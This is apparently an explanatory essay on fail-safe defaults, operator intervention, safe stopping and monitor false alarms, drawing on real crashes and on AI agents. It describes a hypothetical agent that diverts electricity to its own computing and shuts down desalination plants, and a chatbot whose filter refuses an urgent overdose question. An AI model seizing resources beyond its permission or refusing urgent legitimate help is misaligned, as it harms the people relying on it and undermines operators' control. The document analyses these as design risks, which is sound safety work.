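The claim that a fail-safe system needs no operator rests on three premises:

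1. When the system fails, a monitor detects the failure in time, or the failure itself triggers the change.
2. The system can still reach its preset state.
3. The preset state is safe in the circumstances and remains so.

If all three are true of every failure that could cause harm, there is no harm left for an operator to prevent.

However, each premise can be false while the others are true. If the warehouse robot mistakes a plastic sheet for open floor, its brakes work and stopping would be safe, but the monitor detects nothing. If a drone detects that its motors are failing, there may be a safe place to land that it cannot reach. At the English chemical plant that Leveson describes, only the third premise was false, because the computer froze the controls as planned when the reactor still needed more cooling water.

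Small gaps in each premise also add up. Suppose a monitor detects 95 percent of dangerous failures, the system reaches its preset state in 99 percent of those cases, and that state is safe 98 percent of the time. The fail-safe then prevents harm in

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92

of cases, which leaves about 8 in every 100.

For fuel pumps, it is reasonable to argue that these 8 cases may be tolerable if failures are rare, and that a person might do more harm than good. Nobody proposes to add a supervisor to a fuel pump. Manheim and Homewood argue that automatic control alone is sufficient only if engineers have formally described all the relevant systems and every situation in which the limits must apply. Engineers do this routinely for simple machines. But if the context changes or nobody has restricted what the system can do, Manheim and Homewood consider it impossible to design such controls,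 at least until researchers develop reliable formal models of the world. An AI agent that can read a company's email, spend its money and write programs is much closer to this situation than to a fuel pump.

So the argument can succeed for a particular system, but only with evidence about that system. Even then, it covers only preventing harm. The robot that has safely stopped in an aisle may still need someone to repair its camera and restart it.

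### "An intervenable system needs no fail-safe default"

The opposite claim, that an operator makes a fail-safe default unnecessary, has four premises:

1. The operator sees that something is wrong.
2. The operator understands the problem well enough to choose a helpful command.
3. There is enough time for the command to prevent the harm.
4. The command reaches the system and works.

The first premise can become less plausible as a system improves. A regulation on driver assistance, published in the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex, accepts that these systems may not follow every country's traffic rules and relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. It also warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and may supervise it less closely. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA,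 urges regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise automated driving.

An emergency stop makes the second premise easier to satisfy, since the operator only has to recognise danger and press a button. This works because a designer has already established that stopping is safe. When stopping isn't safe, as in an aircraft in flight, the operator has to understand much more. The argument against needing a safe preset state is therefore less convincing for machines that lack one.

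The third premise often depends on what the system does while the operator is thinking. A driver has 10 seconds to respond to a demand to take over because the car keeps steering during that time. A good default gives the operator time to intervene, as a recycle bin does when an AI agent deletes the wrong folder.

The fourth premise fails when the connection breaks, and no operator can make up for that. If a robot loses its radio link, it has to do something without a command. It might carry on to the next shelf or stop where it is, and whatever it does is its default, even if nobody chose it. Systems built without an operator also have defaults.

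Manheim and Homewood also warn about systems that include a person merely to approve the computer's decisions, without any real opportunity for independent judgement. Such a person may have an approval button but lack the information or time to use it sensibly. The argument works only if all four premises describe what the operator can actually do, rather than what is in the job description.

Suppose an operator sees 90 percent of problems, understands 90 percent of those, has enough time to act on 80 percent of the ones they understand, and gets the command through in 99 percent of those cases. The operator then prevents harm about 64 percent of the time. If that rate also held for the 8 in 100 failures that the fail-safe didn't handle, the two safeguards together would leave about 3 in 100 unhandled.

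That estimate is probably too optimistic, because a failure the monitor misses doesn't set off an alarm. If the operator sees only 30 percent of the remaining problems and the other figures stay the same, about 6 in 100 still cause harm. All these figures are invented, but they show why it is misleading to assess the operator and the fail-safe separately and multiply the results. The operator's success rate has to come from the cases the fail-safe doesn't stop.

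### When the fallback and the operator conflict

Adding both safeguards doesn't guarantee that they will work together. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data and navigation units began to produce false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that two minutes later, the flight computers reacted to false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow and pitched the aircraft down. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

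The command lasted less than 2 seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, the captain pulled back on the control stick, but this had no effect for almost 2 seconds, and for longer when the nose dropped again nearly three minutes later. The captain had noticed the problem and responded sensibly, but the protection kept the response from working.

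This doesn't prove that the pilot should always have priority. Suppose a pilot gives a command that the protection would block. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the harm if it is real and the command goes through, and M the harm if it isn't real and the protection blocks the command. Blocking the command has the lower expected harm when

p × L > (1 − p) × M

or, equivalently, when p is greater than M / (L + M). If a stall would be 99 times as bad as a false pitch-down, the protection should block the command whenever the danger has more than a 1 percent chance of being real.

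This helps explain why designers give such protections so much authority. But the probability depends on the quality of the data, and it falls sharply if one sensor contradicts the other two. A sensible design would then give control back to the pilot. The A330's computers compared the three units, but Flight Safety Australia explains that a specific pattern of false values still led them to lower the nose. FlightGlobal reports that, after a redesign, the investigators were confident that the same type of accident wouldn't happen again.

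Under the United Nations regulation on automated cars, whether the driver or the car has control depends on the situation. While the car is stopping because the driver hasn't responded, the driver can regain control by braking, accelerating or steering with their hands on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel alone is enough only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. If a collision is imminent, the car may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or suppress driver input that would cause a collision.

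These exceptions contradict the regulation's introduction, which says the driver can override the system "at any time". In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The change wouldn't entirely remove the contradiction, because the car may also delay deactivation.

Operators can also defeat a fallback by switching it off, as lorry drivers do when they turn off their brake assistant and forget to turn it back on. After the twentieth request for approval, an AI agent's operator might similarly give it blanket permission to delete files. Requiring a double press or a confirmation prevents people from switching off a fallback by accident, but not on purpose.

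Designers can reduce the damage by limiting what each control switches off. Under the United Nations regulation, switching off automated driving must not also switch off separate safety systems such as emergency braking. ISO requires an emergency stop to leave other protective functions working, including those that release trapped people or put out fires. Some machines use an electromagnet to hold the workpiece in place. If the emergency stop cut power to the magnet while the workpiece was still spinning, the workpiece could fly off and hit the person who pressed the button.

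## When the default state causes harm

A fail-safe can detect a failure, reach its preset state as planned and still hurt someone, because that state is dangerous in the circumstances. The machine that drops a spinning workpiece when its magnet loses power has stopped correctly, and so has a warehouse robot that brakes in front of a fire exit. Designers usually choose stopping because a machine at rest has less energy to do harm, but stopping can also do harm, depending on where the machine is and who was relying on it.

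### Stopping or carrying on

Suppose a monitor signals a failure that may or may not be real. Let p be the probability that it is real, H_c the harm of continuing under a real failure, and H_s the harm of stopping. If continuing does no harm when nothing has failed, stopping is better only if

p × H_c > H_s

If a driverless car's monitor signals a possible steering fault, with p = 0.02 and H_c = 100, the expected harm of continuing is 2. On an empty road, the harm of stopping is 1, so the car should stop. The car should keep going if it is on a level crossing, where a train may be coming and the harm of stopping is 50.

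The car should stop when p is above H_s / H_c, which is 1 percent on the empty road and 50 percent on the crossing. A single threshold for the whole journey will therefore be wrong in at least one of these places.

The figures are invented, and the inequality assumes that stopping removes all the danger from the failure. If stopping removes only half, the car gains 0.02 × 50 = 1 by stopping, and the two options are equally good on the empty road. The value of p also has to be realistic, which is hard to ensure if the monitor often gives false alarms.

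The same reasoning applies to any fallback, including one that requires the car to move. After a collision, pulling over may be more dangerous than staying put.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission.

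At about 9:29 p.m., the driverless taxi was waiting without passengers at a red light, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped onto it against the signal. She walked across the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking, carried her for nearly two seconds and threw her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

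The woman landed about 0.8 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi began braking only in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 30 km/h. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her only by braking as soon as she landed, and concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her. Koopman (2024) is more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, noting that the taxi had sped up while she was crossing its lane and didn't slow down when the Nissan hit her in the next lane, although some human drivers would have.

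The taxi's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. It was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a severe collision, but pull over in the outermost lane, away from traffic, after one that its software rated as less severe.

The rating depended partly on which side of the taxi had been hit, which the software worked out from the object's last tracked position. The taxi's body hid all of the woman from its lidar except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the taxi, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

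This mistake alone might not have made the taxi move, since it was already in the outermost lane. But its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position as a place to stop. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi drove off again with the woman underneath.

The taxi reached 12 km/h. Her body resisted the movement, and one wheel began to turn at a different speed from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault in the taxi and stopped it 8.8 seconds after the first impact. If it hadn't stopped, according to Koopman, the taxi might have dragged her as far as 30 metres. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software never identified them.

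Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, but the software misjudged where the woman was. It also failed to recognise her as a person, but this didn't affect the decision to pull over because the software treated everything it hit, other than a vehicle, as a possible pedestrian.

The taxi's fallback was to move, and the alternative was to stay put. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the taxi should stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above 1 in 10,000. It had just hit something that might have been a person and then lost track of it, so there was no basis for putting the chance below that. The decision would be the same if the ratio were 1,000.

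Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for them. He suggests that its designers may have been reacting to heavy criticism of earlier Cruise taxis that had stopped and blocked traffic. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because stopped taxis often and visibly block streets, while a taxi very rarely moves with a person trapped under it.

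Cruise's handling of the aftermath caused much of the damage to the company. When its staff met regulators the next day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings didn't mention the dragging and relied on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection disrupted several of the meetings. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The company then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 cars. It said an update would have kept the taxi stationary in this crash. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its workforce.

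Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Smith (2024) points out that General Motors was also a client of the firm, and that the firm's report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its report has many redactions. Koopman recommends assuming that the two reports present the most favourable picture possible. Even so, both reports describe the pull-over as a serious mistake.

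General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so there was little chance to test the update on the road. Since the crash, ISO has published its standard for minimal risk manoeuvres and a United Nations forum has adopted its regulation for driverless systems, but ISO's tests don't include the kind of pull-over that went wrong in San Francisco. Stopping can also still cause problems, as it did when driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights during a power cut in the city in December 2025.

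### Stopping one part of a larger system

A taxi is a single machine, but many systems consist of parts that depend on one another. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, using an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and an AI agent as examples.

An escalator needs only a simple stop, because anyone can see the danger and press the red button, and stopping usually makes everyone safer. But a sudden halt can throw people off their feet. For non-emergency halts, Washington's metro used a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest over about 1.5 metres.

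Operators have to shut down the parts of a chemical plant in a set order because the plant may contain material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. If someone cuts the power or closes a valve at the wrong moment, the plant may release toxic gas or the reaction may run out of control.

When a train stops on the line, the next train has to stop too, because the first is in its way. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail. The charges went off under the wheels of the next train and warned its driver to stop.

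Shutting down one part of a system can release another, as a 2013 disaster in Quebec shows. On the evening of 5 July, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic and applied too few handbrakes to hold it. The train therefore also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The brakes slowly lost air pressure, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

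Shutting down the locomotive was a sensible response to the fire, but it cut off the air supply that was helping to hold the train. Someone who looked only at the locomotive would have considered it safe.

Stopping an AI agent is what Perez calls a distributed problem, because the agent's work may be spread across models, tools and cloud services that belong to different companies. Each company can stop only its own part of the work. After the agent halts, other software may still carry out tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent.

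In one of Perez's hypothetical scenarios, an agent that allocates electricity diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover, and people have no other supply in the meantime. A real shutdown happened without AI in September 2026, when a bacterial bloom put most of Israel's desalination capacity out of action.

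### An agent halted between two steps

Suppose an agent is switching a customer's car insurance to a cheaper company. After it cancels the old policy, an operator notices something odd and presses the stop button before the agent can buy the new one. The agent can do no further damage, but the customer is uninsured. Stopping would have been harmless a minute earlier, before the cancellation, or a minute later, after the purchase.

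The harm of stopping can therefore change from one step to the next, just as it does when a car drives onto a level crossing. The operator may not know which step the agent has reached. An automatic fallback, such as a time limit, can also halt the agent at a harmful point unless a designer has specified which steps must be completed together.

Sometimes the agent's records don't show whether a step took effect. If the connection drops just after the agent sends a payment, the agent may receive an error even though the payment went through. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error alone doesn't prove that a step had no effect. If the agent restarts and repeats the payment, the customer pays twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, lists such duplicated actions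 among the known failures after a restart.

A bank can avoid carrying out the same payment request twice by giving each request a unique number, keeping a record of the numbers, and ignoring any repeats. The agent's developer can also keep a list, but that won't stop a bank without such a record from carrying out a repeated request.

### Harm from doing nothing

A refusal or a frozen payment can harm the person waiting for an answer or for money, even though doing nothing may look like the safest default.

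Suppose a woman's father has taken twice his usual dose of heart medicine and feels faint, and she asks a chatbot what to do. Her mention of an overdose triggers a filter, and the chatbot refuses to discuss it. She may then lose several minutes looking for help elsewhere.

In an emergency, abstaining may do more harm than an imperfect answer. Under Chow's rule for abstention, a model should answer when its confidence is at least 1 − d, where d is the harm of abstaining relative to that of an error. If abstaining is more harmful than an error, d is above 1, the threshold is negative, and the model should always answer. That condition may hold for advice to call an ambulance, but it is unlikely to hold for a guess about how much of another drug to take.

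The chatbot can therefore withhold the risky part and still help. It can tell the woman to call the emergency services and have the medicine's packaging ready. This advice is useful if she is telling the truth and reveals nothing dangerous if she isn't, so the chatbot doesn't have to decide whether to believe her.

Developers can also end up with a harmful default by leaving a setting unchanged. If a developer builds a health app on Claude Fable 5 and forgets to set up a fallback model, users will get a refusal for every flagged question, even an urgent one.

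Freezing benefit payments raises the same problem. Suppose a system freezes a monthly payment of £600 whenever it suspects fraud, and 2 percent of the payments it freezes are fraudulent. The average saving is

0.02 × £600 = £12

per frozen payment. The other 98 percent of the recipients are entitled to their money and have to wait for it. Freezing the payments is worthwhile only if the delay costs each of them less than £12 / 0.98, or about £12.24. A fee for paying the rent late could easily be more than that.

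The benefit office may not notice the imbalance, because its accounts show the fraud but not the late fees. It also can't rely on complaints to reveal its mistakes, as Saltzer and Schroeder did with refused access to files. Someone who is ill or can't afford a phone call may not complain.

The office could keep paying while it investigates and recover the money later if it finds fraud. But it won't get all of the money back, and recovering an overpayment from someone who made an honest mistake can also cause hardship. Paying enough for food and rent during the investigation would limit the harm on both sides, though someone would have to decide how much is enough.

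### Choosing a safe state by situation

The car with the possible steering fault has a third option, which is to drive off the level crossing and then stop. Suppose that driving those few metres with a real fault has an expected harm of 10 instead of 100, and that stopping on the far side costs 1. The total expected harm is

0.02 × 10 + 1 = 1.2

compared with 2 for continuing the journey and 50 for stopping on the crossing.

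Railways use a similar rule for passenger alarms. On current British carriages, according to Perez, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to stop immediately or go on to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air fly to their next planned landing.

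These rules work because it is easy to tell whether a train is at a platform or an aircraft is in the air. The Cruise taxi also chose its response based on the situation, but it had to infer the situation from a brief view of a leg and a faulty map. A cruder rule of always staying put after a collision would have been much safer that night, but it would also leave a car stopped on a level crossing after a minor bump.

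Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car must stay stopped until it knows the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. Under this rule, cars will sometimes block a road for several minutes because they can't rule out that someone is trapped, even though no one is.

People also need to know how the system has responded. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but no one told them so. They saw little response and couldn't open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

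### Continuing with reduced performance

A system can also keep working within tighter limits. Cruise's filing describes five degraded states, ranked by how well the car could still drive.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Works normally until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
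| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while a backup steers it away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Complete loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

This is more sensible than stopping in a fast lane because of a worn part, but it gives engineers more to test, since every state needs its own behaviour and every change between states can go wrong. The ranking depends mainly on what is wrong with the car. The taxi was in none of these states just before the crash, and it could drag someone because it was fully able to drive.

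Reduced performance can suit software too. An agent that may be malfunctioning could lose permission to spend money but keep permission to read files and answer questions. That protects the customer's account but could leave a bill unpaid, so the designer still has to consider the harm of doing nothing.

### Shutting down in order

Some emergency stops slow a machine down before cutting its power. Chemical plants go further and use an automatic system of sensors, control logic and valves to bring the process to a defined safe state.

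An agent can also have an ordered shutdown. When the operator presses stop, the agent could finish buying the new insurance policy before it halts. A simpler solution is for the agent to always buy the new policy before cancelling the old one. An interruption then leaves the customer paying for two policies for a few days, which is annoying but much better than having none.

An ordered shutdown takes time and depends on parts that must keep working until the end. If the operator pressed stop because the agent was buying the wrong policy, letting it finish the purchase would be a mistake. Operators therefore also need an immediate stop and some indication of what it will interrupt.

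Attackers can also target a shutdown system that runs on software. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state.

### Reversible steps and delays

An agent that has to stop halfway may be able to undo what it has already done. A rollback can't cancel a hotel booking, so developers add a compensating step, an action that reverses the effect of an earlier one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a rule permitting an action with outside effects should also specify how to reverse that action.

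Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, and saving its state before each important step takes up storage. If several agents are working on the same records, undoing one agent's work may disrupt another's. A compensating step can also fail, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* notes, for example because the agent no longer has permission to carry it out. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that code becomes complicated and error-prone when programmers handle all these side effects by hand.

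Such methods are still uncommon in research on agents. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* classified, only 27 provided any way to roll back an action. The survey covers work on memory and governance, so it doesn't show how many commercial agents can roll back actions.

A system can instead delay actions that nobody can reverse. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines delays with compensating steps. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. The bookings go ahead immediately because the agent can cancel them, although the hotel charges a cancellation fee. Atomix holds the email until all the bookings have succeeded and no earlier work that could conflict with them is still running. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

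The researchers tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with a 30 percent chance of a deliberate fault on each action. The agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 percent) without leaving duplicates or half-finished work behind. Most alternatives completed 7 percent or less. But a simpler method, which saves the agent's progress and replays it after a failure, completed 16 of the 30, so this test doesn't show that Atomix is better at recovering from faults.

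Its advantage is clearer for actions that can't be undone. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that the agent shouldn't have sent and released all 500 that it should have. This result depends on the developer correctly labelling emails as irreversible. If the developer labels them as reversible, they go out at once.

Delaying an email can also cause harm. The wait hardly matters for a holiday confirmation, but it could matter a great deal if the email warns a patient about a dangerous drug. If part of the system crashes, the email may stay on hold until someone fixes the problem.

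Delays also don't fully solve the problem of two linked actions that are both irreversible. Atomix can hold them until everything else is ready, but it still has to release them to two different companies. If the first goes through and the second keeps failing, the task is left half finished. Atomix then reports the problem to an operator, who has to deal with the effects of the first action.

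## When the failure goes undetected or the alarm is false

A fallback can only prevent harm if something starts it. In a missed failure, the monitor doesn't detect that something has gone wrong, so the fallback never starts. In a false trip, the fallback starts although nothing has failed. Making a monitor more sensitive reduces missed failures but increases false trips, and making it less sensitive does the opposite, so only a more accurate monitor can reduce both.

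### Failures that raise no alarm

A monitor that tracks a model's confidence will miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs, which had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a system might classify a husky in the snow as a bear with near certainty. Chow's rule for abstention wouldn't help, because the top probability would be well above the threshold.

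Monitors also miss failures that nobody designed them to detect. Suppose a technician cleans the warehouse robot's camera and refits it at a slight tilt. Every distance is now wrong, but every check passes because pictures arrive on time, each distance is physically possible and the control program keeps sending its heartbeat.

A monitor designed to detect sudden changes can miss slow ones. If a robot's distance sensor drifts by a centimetre a week, a monitor that reacts only to jumps of 10 centimetres between readings won't detect the error, even when the sensor is 20 centimetres out. The robot could instead measure its distance to the same wall every morning, since the wall doesn't move.

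A system can also get worse because of where people use it. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to do better on common ones, so the error rate rises when rare cases become common. The National Academies report that this often happens when a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans, adopts a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital. Suppose the system is wrong on 1 percent of common cases and 20 percent of rare ones. If 2 percent of the university's patients are rare cases, the overall error rate there is

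0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 1.4%

If 30 percent of the veterans are rare cases, the figure is 6.7 percent. A detector for unfamiliar inputs may not react at all, because the training data contained a few examples of every type of case.

Failures are hardest to catch when the monitor shares the model's blind spot. Suppose a monitor detects 95 percent of errors in a test, but half of the errors in real use involve clear plastic, which neither the monitor nor the model can distinguish from open floor. The monitor then detects fewer than half of the errors in real use, even though the 95 percent figure was accurate for the different mix of errors in the test.

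### How often language models guess

When a language model doesn't know a fact, its fallback is to admit this. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often they guess instead. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't look anything up and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

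One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct and an answer of 28.0 as incorrect. The "hallucination rate" is

i / (i + p + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions the model didn't answer. Correct answers aren't in the formula, so the rate shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one.

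The company updated the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published later that month, gives rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. OpenAI's next models did slightly worse in November, with rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

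How many questions GPT-6.2 Astra gets wrong also depends on how much it knows, so its figure of 59 percent is not the share of all questions it gets wrong. A comparison of three of the October models shows this. The shares for Opus 5.5 can be calculated from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
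|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |

Opus 5.5 gives many more correct answers than Argon but also about eight times as many wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score weights correct and wrong answers equally, which puts Opus 5.5 slightly ahead, 48 to 46. If wrong answers counted double, Argon would lead 44 to 31.

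The test measures missed failures but not false trips. Argon may have left some questions unanswered that it would have got right, and the published rates don't show how many. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Testers could estimate the false trips by asking the unanswered questions again and requiring a guess.

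The questions are also deliberately difficult, and a model that can search the web should make fewer mistakes. But the models had explicit instructions to abstain when unsure, and several of the best still guessed wrong about half the time when they didn't know the answer. Developers can lower this rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut it on the earlier version of the test from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

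### Unfamiliar pictures in familiar places

A detector for unfamiliar pictures has a different weakness. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), Dietterich describes an experiment he published with Guyer in 2022. They trained a neural network to recognise six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and then looked at how it represented pictures from the other four.

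The network turned each picture into 384 numbers, which together mark a point in an abstract space. Training had pulled the six known classes outwards from the centre into separate clusters. Most pictures from the four new classes stayed near the centre, but many landed inside the known classes' clusters.

One common type of detector measures how far a new point is from the nearest training example. Another estimates how common similar points were in training. Both can flag a picture that lands far from every cluster, but neither can flag one that lands inside a cluster, whatever the threshold. Looking for points on the outside of the space wouldn't work either, since the unfamiliar pictures were mostly in the middle.

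Dietterich's preferred remedy is to train on far more varied data, including synthetic pictures and pictures with added snow, rain or noise. A network that has learned to represent many kinds of wheels, boards and riders should be able to detect that a one-wheeled electric skateboard is new.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that detects nearly every failure can produce mostly false alarms, because failures are rare. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 decisions, and its monitor detects 95 percent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other decisions. About 99 percent of its alarms will be false.

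In a million decisions, there are 100 failures. The monitor detects 95 of them and misses 5. It also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the remaining 999,900 decisions, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

or just under 1 percent. Detecting all 100 failures would barely change this. To make half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

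A monitor like this can still be worth having. If stopping removes the danger, it is the better choice whenever a failure would do more than about 106 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. A robot that might crush someone's foot easily meets that condition if a stop takes ten seconds. But the calculation holds only if the robot stops at every alarm, and the people who work with it may not put up with that.

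If a person spends two minutes checking each alarm, the alarms from the million decisions will take 336 hours to check. After a hundred false alarms in a row, many people will start clearing alarms without checking them. They may also switch the monitor off, as some lorry drivers do with a brake assistant, and then all 100 failures will go undetected instead of 5.

Machines that check themselves many times a second need much lower false-alarm rates. At ten checks a second, a rate of 1 percent would stop the warehouse robot 360 times an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the false stops to about one every 28 hours if false alarms were independent. In practice they often aren't, because a reflection that causes a false alarm in one picture will probably cause one in the next two. Waiting for two more pictures also delays a genuine stop by 0.2 seconds.

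The designer can instead raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent and detection to 70 percent. Alarms per million decisions fall from about 10,100 to 1,070, while missed failures rise from 5 to 30. It is easy to weaken a monitor too much this way, because everyone who works near the robot will notice the drop in alarms, but nobody will notice the additional missed failures until one of them hurts someone.

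The same arithmetic applies to detecting misuse of language models. Anthropic's classifier for the Fable 5 bypass misses few attempts, but nearly all coding requests are harmless, so even a slight increase in false alarms affects far more ordinary programmers than attackers.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

The way Uber's engineers dealt with false alarms in their self-driving test cars contributed to a death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The main account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

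The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system and a safety driver behind the wheel. According to the NTSB, the road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the system had been driving for about 19 minutes. Its radar and lidar first registered Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles (69 kilometres) per hour, according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's early findings.

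The sensors worked, but the software didn't recognise her as a pedestrian crossing the road, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports. It kept changing its classification of her. *Blind Spot*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking each time, so it didn't work out that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left before impact, it classified her as a stationary obstacle and planned to steer around her.

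The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay, called "action suppression", to keep the car from making extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

A rough calculation shows what the delay cost. At 40 miles per hour, or 17.9 metres per second, the car was about 21.5 metres from Herzberg when it recognised the emergency. If it had immediately begun to slow at 7 metres per second squared, its speed on reaching her would have been

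√(17.9² − 2 × 7 × 21.5) ≈ 4.4 metres per second

or 16 km/h. She would also have had another 0.7 seconds to get out of the way. With the same braking one second later, the car would have hit her at 59 km/h. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the true difference would have been smaller, but it could still have been the difference between an injury and a death.

The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the investigation notes that Volvo's own collision-avoidance systems were also inactive at the time. That left only the safety driver, who braked only after the impact and, according to Fortune (2019), had been watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one.

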